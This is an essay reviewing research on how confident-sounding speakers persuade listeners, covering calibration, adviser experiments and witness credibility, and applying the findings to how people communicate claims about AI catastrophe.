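# The confidence heuristic: how certain-sounding speakers persuade, and what follows for public claims about AI catastrophe

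## What it means to sound certain, and how persuasion is measured

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that whoever sounds surer probably knows more and is the one to follow. Listeners use it when they cannot check what a speaker knows. Psychologists have studied it mainly in advice, testimony and group decisions, where one person must decide how far to rely on another. Their work also bears on public claims about AI. Someone who fears that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe can say "it will happen", or say "it may happen" and give a probability. One argument for saying "it will happen" is that audiences follow certainty and discount percentages. Judging that argument requires knowing what it means to sound certain and what counts as persuasion.

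### Feeling sure, sounding sure and being right

Most researchers on judgement use "confidence" to mean a person's expectation that a decision, opinion or recommendation is correct. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, adopts that definition after comparing it with several others. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, treats confidence as a continuum from complete certainty to doubt.

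That expectation is private, so a listener can observe only expressed confidence, meaning how sure the speaker sounds. This may be higher or lower than how sure the speaker feels. Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, give the example of a politician who doubts a policy but defends it very confidently to win over voters, and of an employee who is certain the manager is wrong but says so tentatively to avoid friction. Similarly, a speaker who privately puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% but says "it will happen" sounds surer than they feel, while one who is privately almost certain but speaks of "a serious risk" sounds less sure.

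People adjust how confident they sound, relative to how confident they are, to suit their purposes. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) had participants play advisers who competed with a rival for a client's attention. The advisers overstated their confidence more after the client had chosen the rival. So a speaker may sound confident because they know the subject or because they feel ignored.

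People who are more certain are right somewhat more often, but the link is weak, and people misjudge it when they compare themselves with others. In one set of experiments that Woo reviews, pairs of participants tried to work out which of them was more accurate. They succeeded half the time, no better than chance, yet were on average 74% certain they had chosen correctly.

### Calibration and overconfidence

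Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about eighty of them right. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes a simple test in which people answer questions and say how sure they are of each answer. They are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the share of answers they get right, and underconfident if it is lower.

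The guide contrasts American weather forecasters with nine physicians who judged in more than 1,500 cases whether a patient had pneumonia. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) summarises a study of a third group, economic forecasters, which covers 16,559 forecasts going back to 1968.

| Forecasters | How sure they were | How often they were right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
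| Weather forecasters predicting rain | 80% | 80% | Behavioural Insights Team |
| Physicians diagnosing pneumonia | 80% | about 20% | Behavioural Insights Team |
| Professional economic forecasters, on average | 53% | 23% | The Irish Times |
| Professional economic forecasters when completely sure | 100% | about 67% | The Irish Times |

The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the difference between the weather forecasters and the physicians to feedback. Forecasters learn within hours whether it rained, while a physician may wait a long time to learn whether a diagnosis was right. This is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because the economic forecasters also received regular feedback and stayed badly overconfident.

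Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so it can't be assessed from just one. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, a dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast implies a dry day one time in five. A single dry day would refute only a flat "it will rain". An isolated forecast of an unprecedented event, such as an AI catastrophe, is therefore hard to score, and observers have to judge the forecaster's calibration from their other predictions.

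A speaker can also be calibrated without giving listeners much help in deciding which claims to believe. For example, someone who is 60% sure of every claim and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but is just as confident when wrong as when right. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, therefore separate calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across judgements. This distinction matters when reading the literature because in some experiments on trust, "well calibrated" only means confident when right and unconfident when wrong.

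*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers also use "overconfidence" to mean three different things: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and holding beliefs with too much precision. A person can be overconfident in one sense and underconfident in another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did while wrongly believing they did worse than others. Excessive precision is the most persistent of the three, and it is the kind at issue when someone states as certain what the evidence makes only likely.

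### How speakers express confidence

The plainest way to express confidence is to state a claim without qualification, as in "it will rain". A speaker can also give a number or add a hedging word such as "may" or "probably". Small changes in wording matter. Wesson expects that more viewers would take an umbrella if a television forecaster were "sure" that it will rain than if the forecaster were "fairly sure".

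Speakers also convey confidence through their voices. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, review experiments in which confident speakers talked faster and louder, lowered their pitch at the end of sentences, and spoke in a deeper voice. In some of these experiments, researchers digitally altered the pitch of a recording but kept the words the same. The lower version sounded more confident to listeners and persuaded them more.

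Of these signs, falling intonation seems more reliable than a low voice. For *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (2021), Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues played 20 French speakers 880 pairs of invented words and asked which of each pair sounded more certain. A computer had randomly varied the words' pitch, loudness and timing. Words sounded more certain when their pitch fell towards the end, but average pitch did little to predict the choices. In a session a week apart, the same listeners judged which word sounded more dishonest, and nearly the same acoustic pattern drove their answers. A hesitant speaker may therefore seem dishonest as well as less expert.

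Pauses, fillers, shrugs and upturned palms suggest doubt, while an assertive posture suggests confidence. Someone who answers first in a group can also look surer than someone who waits. In the experiments of *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, observers judged fairly accurately how confident another person was just by watching that person do a task, without any speech.

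A speaker's words and manner can convey different levels of certainty. Someone can say "about 30%" in a quick, firm voice, or "we are all going to die" with a nervous laugh. Where researchers have compared the two, words seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. Woo cites experiments in which confident people swayed their partners to a similar degree face to face and over a computer, which suggests that the effect does not depend on manner. This gives some reason to apply the laboratory evidence, most of which consists of written advice with a confidence level attached, to the wording of a book or public statement.

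### The adviser experiment

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a procedure called the judge–adviser system. A participant, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities or the price of a flat. The judge then sees an estimate from an adviser, who may be another participant, a supposed expert or someone the experimenter invented. Finally, the judge gives a revised estimate, often with a cash reward for accuracy. The experimenter can then compare the change in the judge's estimate with the advice.

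The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 150 pounds, an adviser says 180, and the participant settles on 170. The participant has moved 20 pounds out of a possible 30, so the weight given to the advice is 20/30, or 0.67. Staying at 150 would give 0, moving to 165 would give 0.5, and adopting 180 would give 1.

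The formula divides by zero if the advice equals the first estimate. A participant who moves away from the advice, to 140, scores −0.33, but many researchers use absolute values, which turn this into +0.33, the same score as for moving up to 160. According to Woo, final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice about 95% of the time, and researchers often discard the rest. This loses little when people are estimating weight or distance, but the loss could be serious for alarming claims on a contested subject, because whether listeners move away from a claim is one of the things a speaker would most want to know.

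On average, people give advice less weight than they should. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 independent data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel part of the error in each. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting. It may be somewhat larger than these figures imply, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

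In two experiments, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, asked Americans to estimate the number of animals in a picture or to predict the 2020 presidential vote in each state. Participants saw a peer's estimate and confidence, and learned nothing about anyone's accuracy until the end. On average, they gave the peer's estimate a weight of 0.37 for the animals and 0.30 for the election. When participants were unsure of their own answer, a confident peer raised that weight by 0.12 in the animal task and 0.08 in the election task, compared with an unconfident peer. When they were sure, the gain was about 0.05 in both. These effects are small. In the example of the 30-pound gap, a gain of 0.12 amounts to less than four pounds.

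An average weight can also mislead about what individuals do. Ten listeners who each move 40% of the way toward the advice produce a weight of 0.4, and so do four who adopt it outright and six who ignore it. Those are quite different results for anyone trying to build a political movement. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that treats ignoring, adopting and compromising as distinct choices. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised.

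When the estimate is itself a probability, a hedged speaker can get more weight than a certain one and still move the listener less. In an invented example, a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One speaker says that it will happen, which amounts to 100%, and the listener moves to 24%. Another says 30%, and the listener moves to 15%. The flat claim moved the listener 19 of a possible 95 points, a weight of 0.2, and the hedged claim 10 of a possible 25, a weight of 0.4. The hedged speaker got twice the weight but shifted the listener about half as far. Woo also reports that people tend to discount advice more heavily the further it lies from their own view, which works against the flat claim. Comparisons of certain and hedged speakers therefore have to state whether they measure weight or movement.

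### Credibility and influence

Researchers can also ask listeners what they think of the speaker. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) measured both influence and credibility in the same experiments. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for the confident advisers and 30% for the cautious ones. The experimenters set accuracy independently of confidence, so a confident adviser was no more likely to be right. They measured influence by the weight of advice, and credibility by asking participants how far they agreed with six statements, including that the adviser was competent and that they trusted the adviser.

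The two measures agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.44 in the first experiment (184 participants) and 0.20 in the second (377 participants). Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings accounted for roughly 19% and 4% of the variation in influence. The agreement was this weak even though one of the six statements was "I took my advisor's advice".

Sah and colleagues suggest three reasons why credibility ratings and the weight of advice may not correlate closely. The weight of advice may be the noisier measure, which would weaken the correlation. Ratings record what people consciously think of an adviser, while a revised estimate may also reflect influence they don't notice. And credibility and influence may be different things with different causes, since a person can have reservations about an adviser and still use the adviser's estimate for lack of a better one.

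Noise does not fully explain why ratings of advisers and changes in participants' estimates can give different results. In one condition of the second experiment, participants could learn whether the adviser had been right only by giving up a lottery ticket. They rated accurate advisers higher than inaccurate ones, 3.35 to 3.06 on a five-point scale, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to the ratings. When revising their estimates, however, they gave confident advisers a weight of 0.77 and cautious ones 0.54, and accuracy made no reliable difference. Noise in the estimates could hide an effect, but it is a poor explanation for a clear effect of confidence that did not appear in the steadier ratings. Ratings and estimates also differed among participants who got no information about accuracy. They rated confident advisers at 3.54, compared with 4.41 among participants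 who could see confident advisers' accuracy, but moved their estimates just as far towards the advice.

The participants were mostly students guessing strangers' weights, with no views of their own to defend, so the size of the gap may not carry over to arguments about AI. But the gap still makes some evidence ambiguous, because an audience may tell a pollster that the careful forecaster is more trustworthy and still have moved further towards the one who claimed certainty. The ratings still matter because, as Sah and colleagues point out, perceived credibility feeds an adviser's reputation, which affects whether anyone asks for their advice again.

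## Why listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge

The participants in Sah and colleagues' experiments followed confident advisers even though the advisers' confidence bore no relation to their accuracy. That was a mistake in the laboratory, but following confident people works well in many everyday situations. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen named the confidence heuristic in a 1995 paper that showed when following the more confident person is the best choice. Their work was purely theoretical and used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several people's choices. Pulford, Colman and colleagues reported the first experiments on the whole heuristic in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018).

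### The 1995 model

Thomas and McFadyen considered two people with the same interests who have to make a choice. Both do best if they agree on the better option, second best if they agree on a worse one, and worst if they fail to agree. They can talk freely, but one has better information that is hard to convey directly, so its strength has to come across in how that person speaks.

Thomas and McFadyen then assumed that speakers sound as sure as their evidence warrants, and that listeners find a claim more persuasive the more confidently someone states it. They proved that, under these assumptions, the pair reliably reaches the best joint decision without either person having to inspect the other's evidence.

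Pulford and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much prefers the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Invented numbers show how much the friends gain by listening for confidence. Suppose Ava's information points to the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben's 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. There are four possibilities:

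| Ava's information | Ben's information | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |

The friends disagree 42% of the time. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they choose the better restaurant in half of those cases, which makes 54 + 21 = 75% of the time overall. If they follow whoever sounds surer, and Ava sounds surer because she has better evidence, they choose it 54 + 36 = 90% of the time.

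Ava would also have got 90% on her own. Ben's opinion never improves the choice, because Ava is right in 36 of every 42 disagreements. So if the friends knew that Ava was better informed, they could let her decide. The heuristic is useful when they don't know who is better informed. Suppose Ava has the 90% information on half of their evenings out and Ben has it on the other half. Always letting Ava decide then gives 75%, but following whoever sounds surer still gives 90%.

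All of this depends on the better-informed friend being the one who sounds surer. If that happens with probability *q*, whoever's information is right on the night, then

share of correct choices = 60% + 30% × *q*

With *q* = 1, the friends get 90% right. With *q* = 0.5, confidence has nothing to do with knowledge, and they get 75% right, the same as if they tossed a coin to decide whose answer to use. If Ben knows less but always sounds surer, *q* is 0 and they get 60% right.

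Shared interests help keep *q* high. If Ben bluffs, he has to eat the worse meal too. If his cousin owned the Italian restaurant, he might gain from bluffing, and Ava would have good reason to ignore how sure he sounded.

Honest partners can also blur the signal, because *q* falls if they come to sound alike. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that the confidence ratings of people who work in pairs tend to shift towards each other over repeated trials. If Ava and Ben both ended up sounding 75% sure, they would be back to tossing a coin.

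The heuristic should matter most where reasons are hard to put into words. Pulford and colleagues contrast such judgements with problems that have a demonstrable answer, where someone who knows the solution can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding especially sure. Public debate about AI has features of both, because anyone can read the arguments but most listeners cannot check them. Those listeners may easily rely on a speaker's confidence instead of the evidence.

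### Choosing between two advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at the term "confidence heuristic" without knowing of Thomas and McFadyen's paper. In three experiments, they showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well calibrated estimates, while the other's were extreme and overconfident.

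Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release issued before the work was published, describes a study in which two advisers made forecasts about 24 fictional stocks and called the same number correctly. The advisers differed only in how extreme their probabilities were. If both expected a stock to rise, one might put the chance at 65% and the other at 90%, but both would be right if it rose and wrong if it fell. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

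The later experiments help to explain the preference. In the second and third, students thought the extreme adviser knew more. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed the adviser had made. Both beliefs were associated with the preference for that adviser. So students used confidence to judge advisers when they lacked a track record, and it also distorted their impression of the track record itself. It favoured the extreme adviser, although the moderate adviser's probabilities were the better guide.

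The participants were students making hypothetical choices about invented people, and Pulford and colleagues point out that research of this kind has usually involved no money. Price and Stone also wrote the advisers' probabilities themselves, so their experiments concern only the listener's half of the heuristic, the tendency to credit confident people with knowledge. They do not test whether people with better evidence sound surer. If such people don't, the listener's habit would be a bad one.

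### From evidence to confidence to agreement

Pulford and colleagues tested both halves together. Their first experiment used 28 pairs of students. Each partner held a computer-generated likeness of a criminal, of the kind police make from a witness's description, and tried to pick out the same person from nine photographs. On the key trials, one partner's likeness closely resembled the culprit, while the other's resembled none of the nine. The partners swapped these roles from trial to trial. They had two minutes to talk and could not show each other their pictures. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

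In the second experiment, 82 participants did a simpler task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One partner's target nearly matched one of the shapes, and the other partner's was midway between the two. The third experiment used the same shapes with 78 participants, some of whom talked face to face while others exchanged instant messages from separate rooms. The figures below are rounded.

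| Experiment | Average confidence with strong and weak evidence (0–100) | Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Pair agreed on another answer | Pair disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faces, nine options | 70 and 57 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| 2. Shapes, two options | 84 and 68 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| 3. Shapes, in person or by text | 82 and 71 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

People with strong evidence were more confident in all three experiments, and their partners usually went along with them. The strength of the evidence explained about half of the relevant variation in who prevailed in the face task (a partial eta squared of 0.51) and around 90% in the shape tasks (0.94 and 0.88). Pulford and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 3.95 for the second experiment, meaning the two averages, 86% and 8%, were almost four standard deviations apart. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 a large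 effect.

That last figure overstates how much persuasion took place. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on the right answer as a success for the better-informed partner, but with only two shapes to choose from, many pairs would have agreed without talking. In a pilot study, people judging alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% of the time with weak evidence. Two such people choosing independently would agree on the right shape 48% of the time (0.905 × 0.53), agree on the wrong one 4% of the time, and disagree the other 48%. Talking reduced disagreement from about 48% to 6%. Agreement on the right shape rose by 38 points and agreement on the wrong one by about 3, so nearly all the resolved disagreements were settled in favor of the better-informed partner.

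By the same reasoning, the face task gave stronger evidence that people changed their minds, although its headline figures are lower. People with the poor likeness chose the culprit only 7% of the time in the pilot, but 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. People with the good likeness found the culprit 73% of the time alone, but only 66% of the time in pairs. Some let a partner with worse evidence talk them out of the right answer, perhaps to avoid an argument.

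A more basic doubt is whether confidence itself persuaded people, because Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of people's evidence and did not directly vary how sure they sounded. Someone with a good likeness could persuade a partner by describing the suspect's ears. Participants also rated their confidence after the discussion, so the ratings partly reflect whether the partner had agreed. The recordings do contain clear cases of the heuristic. In one, a participant asked how sure the partner was about face 7, heard "near 75 to 80", and replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7." The doubt also applies less to the shape tasks, because there was so little to describe. In a typical conversation in the third experiment, one person suggested "A", the other repeated it, and the first said "Yeah".

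In conversations that short, the main sign of confidence was who named an answer first. In the third experiment, people with strong evidence named one first on 73% of trials. The more often participants were first with an answer, the more often they prevailed, and this correlation was about as strong when their evidence was weak (0.43) as when it was strong (0.40). Speaking first without naming an answer, often to ask something such as which one the partner thought it was, brought no reliable advantage.

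Speakers who know little can easily answer first and sound sure. Among participants with weak evidence, those who scored high on dominance and low on openness were more persuasive, but personality made no difference when the evidence was strong. The heuristic worked in these experiments because most people held back when they knew little. Listeners would defer just as much to a speaker who never held back, even if that speaker knew little.

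Pulford and colleagues had expected text messages to weaken the effect, but partners who messaged each other did as well as partners who met. The experiment had 39 pairs, a number chosen to detect large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### When listeners have views of their own

The partner with weak evidence in these experiments had little reason to resist the other's answer. But most audiences already have some opinion on a subject, and how firmly they hold it affects how much a confident speaker can move them. The animal and election experiments showed that a peer's confidence most influences people who are unsure of their own answers.

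Gradassi and colleagues found that unsure participants who saw a confident peer's estimate gave it an average weight of 0.50 in the animal task (203 participants) and 0.37 in the election task (213 participants). A weight of 0.50 means they counted the stranger's estimate as equal to their own. In every other combination of task and confidence levels, participants favoured their own estimate on average.

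Participants usually compromised, settling between their own estimate and the peer's in 72% of rounds in the animal task and 60% in the election task. They kept their own estimate in 19% and 30% of rounds, respectively, and copied the peer's in fewer than one in ten. A small group did most of the copying. A confident peer made unsure participants more likely both to compromise and to copy. Speakers who sound certain therefore seem to move many unsure listeners part of the way and convert a few completely.

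Gradassi and colleagues also checked whether people gave more weight to predictions that favoured their own political side. They found no credible difference, and participants who considered themselves experts adjusted their predictions about as much as everyone else. This suggests that the effect of confidence extends beyond neutral subjects such as counting animals. But predicting how a state will vote is very different from endorsing a contested view. A voter gives up little by accepting that the other party will win somewhere, and the result is soon known.

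If the pattern carries over, a confident warning about AI should be most persuasive to undecided people and least to those already sure that the danger is imaginary. The second group may include many of the people a speaker most wants to persuade.

### When interests conflict

Thomas and McFadyen's proof applies to people who want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues describe a case where interests differ, in which a used-car dealer confidently tells a customer that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more about the car than the customer, but wants to sell it, so the customer should give the dealer's confidence little weight.

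Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, put students in a similar position. They used the shape task again, with one partner better informed than the other, but changed the payoffs. Each partner stood to receive £30 if both chose the right shape and £20 if both chose the wrong one. If only one was right, that person stood to receive £60 and the other £0 or £10. In this game, which game theorists call Deadlock, a well-informed player does best by writing down the right answer while steering the partner to the wrong one. The experimenters explained the payoffs, gave no feedback on who had been right, and paid two participants, chosen by lottery, for one decision each. They analysed 1,296 trials from 54 pairs.

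The better-informed players followed four main courses:

| What the better-informed player did | Share of trials | Average payoff | Partner chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right answer first and kept to it | about 63% | £36.00 | 80% |
| Let the partner answer first, then gave the right answer | 26.5% | £36.70 | 78% |
| Named the wrong answer first and kept to it | about 4% | £54.20 | 19% |
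| Let the partner answer first, then gave the wrong answer | about 3% | £52.10 | 26% |

Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman conclude that players tried to deceive on roughly a third of trials, mainly by holding back the answer to seem less sure. On this reading, players could mislead without lying, because a partner who follows the confidence heuristic would trust the right answer less when it finally came.

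Other results suggest that much of the holding back was not meant to deceive. In the third 2018 experiment, where nobody could gain by misleading a partner, people with strong evidence still let the other person make the first suggestion on 27% of trials. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman found an only slightly higher rate, 31%, in the 2025 experiment. Players who held back and then gave the right answer also earned only 70p more on average than those who gave it at once. The clear deception was giving wrong answers, which players did on about 9% of trials.

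The listeners' behaviour fits the theory less well than the speakers' does. The listeners all knew that a partner could profit by misleading them, so they had the same reason for suspicion as the car buyer. Yet they seem to have trusted confident liars about as much as confident truth-tellers. They chose the right answer 80% of the time when a partner honestly named it first, and they followed the lie 81% of the time when a partner named the wrong answer first and stuck to it, though the second figure rests on only about 50 trials.

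Their trust was reasonable in this setting, because better-informed players who answered first gave the right answer about ten times as often as the wrong one. On 13% of all trials, partners rejected an honest first answer and ended up with the lowest payoff. Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman suggest that some people reject attempts to persuade them because they feel their freedom is threatened, but their study did not measure this. Students facing a stranger across a table, for a small chance of winning £60, may be more honest than a dealer whose income depends on the sale. Higher stakes could produce both more lying and more suspicion.

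So it is wise to follow a confident speaker when speaker and listener share interests. Shared interests are a poorer guide to whether people will do so, because listeners kept trusting confident speakers even when the payoffs gave them reason to stop.

Speakers respond to such incentives. In Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), participants stated how confident they were about their scores on an IQ test, then decided whether to enter two-player tournaments that the higher score would win. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain by deterring a rival from entering, and both men and women understated it when they stood to gain by encouraging a rival to enter.

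If a warning of AI catastrophe is sincere, the speaker and the audience have the strongest possible interest in common, since the catastrophe would kill them both. But the audience has to judge whether it is sincere. A listener who suspects that the speaker wants attention, funding or favourable regulation has much the same reason for doubt as the car buyer, and a more confident tone does nothing to remove it.

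### Do experts persuade more by sounding unsure?

The experiments so far support the expectation that, other things equal, sounding surer persuades more. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, argued that this depends on who is speaking. In their account, people expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be unsure, and a source who breaks that expectation draws interest, which gives the message more influence. This incongruity hypothesis predicts that amateurs persuade more when they sound certain and experts when they admit doubt. They reported support for it in three experiments, one of which used a restaurant recommendation.

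The claim that experts persuade more people by hedging matters here because many of the people who warn about AI are experts. If it were true, the case for categorical claims would fail for the speakers best placed to make them.

Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 participants. Their study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected the data, so a disappointing result could not prevent publication. They found no sign of the reversal, in which experts persuade less when they sound certain. Certainty helped expert sources (*d* = 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.52) and had a small effect for non-experts that could easily have been chance (*d* = 0.10, from −0.10 to 0.34).

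Across both kinds of source, certainty raised persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.25 in an extended version of the experiment that controlled for the reason the source gave for being sure or unsure. Even the larger effect is small. A randomly chosen reader of a confident recommendation would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of an unsure one about 57% of the time, against 50% if confidence made no difference. Løhre and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on the reason given or on how much readers dislike uncertainty, and neither mattered in the way they had predicted.

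The restaurant effect is far smaller than the 3.95 of the shape experiment, but the two figures measure different things. In the shape experiment, partners earned money by agreeing, one of them really did know more, and each figure was averaged over several trials. None of this is true of a stranger's opinion of a restaurant. A public statement about AI is more like the restaurant recommendation, since readers gain nothing by agreeing with the speaker and usually cannot question them. The smaller figure is therefore the better guide to what a confident tone alone might add.

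The failed replication covered one of Karmarkar and Tormala's three experiments, and it counts against one explanation of why doubt might help an expert. Other work suggests that sounding less sure can help for a different reason that depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, as the heuristic predicts, but high scorers tended to see the highly confident forecaster as incompetent and rated a moderately confident one as more expert. The reversal appeared with forecasts about finance, products and sport, and disappeared when the situation seemed to allow certainty.

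This seems at odds with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard were more inclined to prefer the extreme adviser. But the two measures differ, since a person can enjoy thinking and still trust a first impression. Palmeira and Heath's exception for predictable situations also helps explain their result. Being 99% sure that the sun will rise sounds sensible, but being 99% sure of next year's share prices sounds naive. Most people would probably say that the effects of a technology that does not yet exist are closer in predictability to share prices than to the sunrise, so a categorical claim about those effects may make reflective listeners think less of the speaker.

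Palmeira and Heath also varied how much an adviser's confidence changed across several forecasts. Advisers whose confidence changed more seemed more expert, sometimes even when their average confidence was lower. An adviser who is nearly certain about some things and doubtful about others gives listeners a reason to think that the certainty reflects knowledge. If Ben sounded equally sure about every restaurant in town, Ava would have no such reason.

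## Why a confident error should cost more than a cautious one

Suppose Ben recommends the Italian restaurant and the friends have a terrible meal. Ava will probably trust his next recommendation less if he said he was certain than if he said he was guessing. Psychologists explain this in two ways. One is that Ava has learned that Ben's certainty is a poor guide to the facts. The other is that Ben's certainty was a kind of pledge, and Ava holds him to it. Both explanations predict that people trust a confident speaker more than a cautious one at first, but may trust the confident one less if both turn out to be wrong.

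### The presumption of calibration

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed in 2008 that listeners follow confident speakers because they initially assume that a speaker is well calibrated. Once listeners can compare a speaker's confidence with the speaker's accuracy, they judge the speaker by how well the two match. Sah and colleagues point out that this "presumption of calibration" predicts the same behaviour as the confidence heuristic until the listener learns who was right. After that, a listener using the heuristic will keep following the more confident speaker, while one who only presumed calibration will reconsider.

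Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and two colleagues had already tested the idea with imaginary trials in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first experiment, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. According to Jarrett's summary, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), students found the sure witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. An unsure witness who had made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who had made none.

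That experiment is weak evidence by itself because each version had only about a dozen readers. In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a sure witness and an unsure one, and found the sure witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so a confident error on a side issue can reduce trust in a speaker on the main one. A campaigner who confidently gives the wrong date for an AI milestone might likewise lose trust on the larger question of catastrophe.

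Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, ran a similar experiment online with 108 participants. Two witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants at first rated the confident witness's credibility at 4.38 on a six-point scale and the hesitant witness's at 3.79, and 63% chose to believe the confident one. After they learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, the confident witness's rating fell to 2.67, the hesitant witness's rose to 4.10, and the share who believed the confident one dropped to 22%.

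The unsure witness in this experiment hesitated over the passenger but spoke as firmly as his rival about the accident and the weather. The result therefore favours speakers who hedge only the claims they are unsure of, and it provides little evidence about speakers who hedge everything.

### What one error tells a listener

An invented example shows why a sensible listener would react this way. Suppose half of all speakers are reliable. When they say flatly that something will happen, they are right 95% of the time, and when they say they are 70% sure, they are right 70% of the time. The other half are unreliable and are right half the time, however sure they sound. A listener who can't tell the two groups apart hears one claim and learns whether it was true.

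Imagine 100 reliable and 100 unreliable speakers each making a flat claim. Five of the reliable speakers will be wrong, and so will 50 of the unreliable ones. So only 5 of the 55 speakers who were wrong are reliable, or 9%. The same arithmetic gives the other results:

| Claim | Reliable speakers who are wrong | Unreliable speakers who are wrong | Chance the speaker is reliable after a miss | Chance the speaker is reliable after a hit |
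|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will happen" | 5 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 9% | 66% |
| "I'm 70% sure" | 30 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 37.5% | 58% |

The listener's trust in the speaker started at 50%. A flat claim raises it by 16 points if it comes true and lowers it by 41 if it fails. A hedged claim raises it by 8 points or lowers it by 12.5. After one failed flat claim, the speaker would need four correct flat claims in a row to get back above 50%. After one failed hedged claim, two correct hedged claims would be enough.

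Errors count for more than successes in this example because unreliable speakers are often right by luck, while reliable speakers are rarely wrong when they sound certain. Bailey and colleagues point to similar research on advice, in which bad advice shapes a reputation more than good advice does, and they attribute this to people's dislike of risk. In the example, the asymmetry appears even though the listener is indifferent to risk.

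The example also shows when bluffing helps a speaker's reputation. If a reliable speaker is privately 70% sure and hedges, the listener will end up, on average, 52% confident that she is reliable once the result is known. If she makes the flat claim instead, the average is 49%, because the 30% chance of a large drop outweighs the larger gain from being right. With these numbers, the flat claim is better for her reputation only if her chance of being right is above about 80%. This assumes that the listener learns the result, since a flat claim that is never checked does not hurt her reputation.

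A flat prediction that fails damages the speaker's credibility more when the listener takes it literally. A listener who hears "it will happen" as emphasis for "I'm 80% sure" would still see a 29% chance that the speaker is reliable after a miss. One who takes it to mean there is no chance of error would be certain the speaker is unreliable. A speaker who means the flat wording only as emphasis cannot control how listeners take it.

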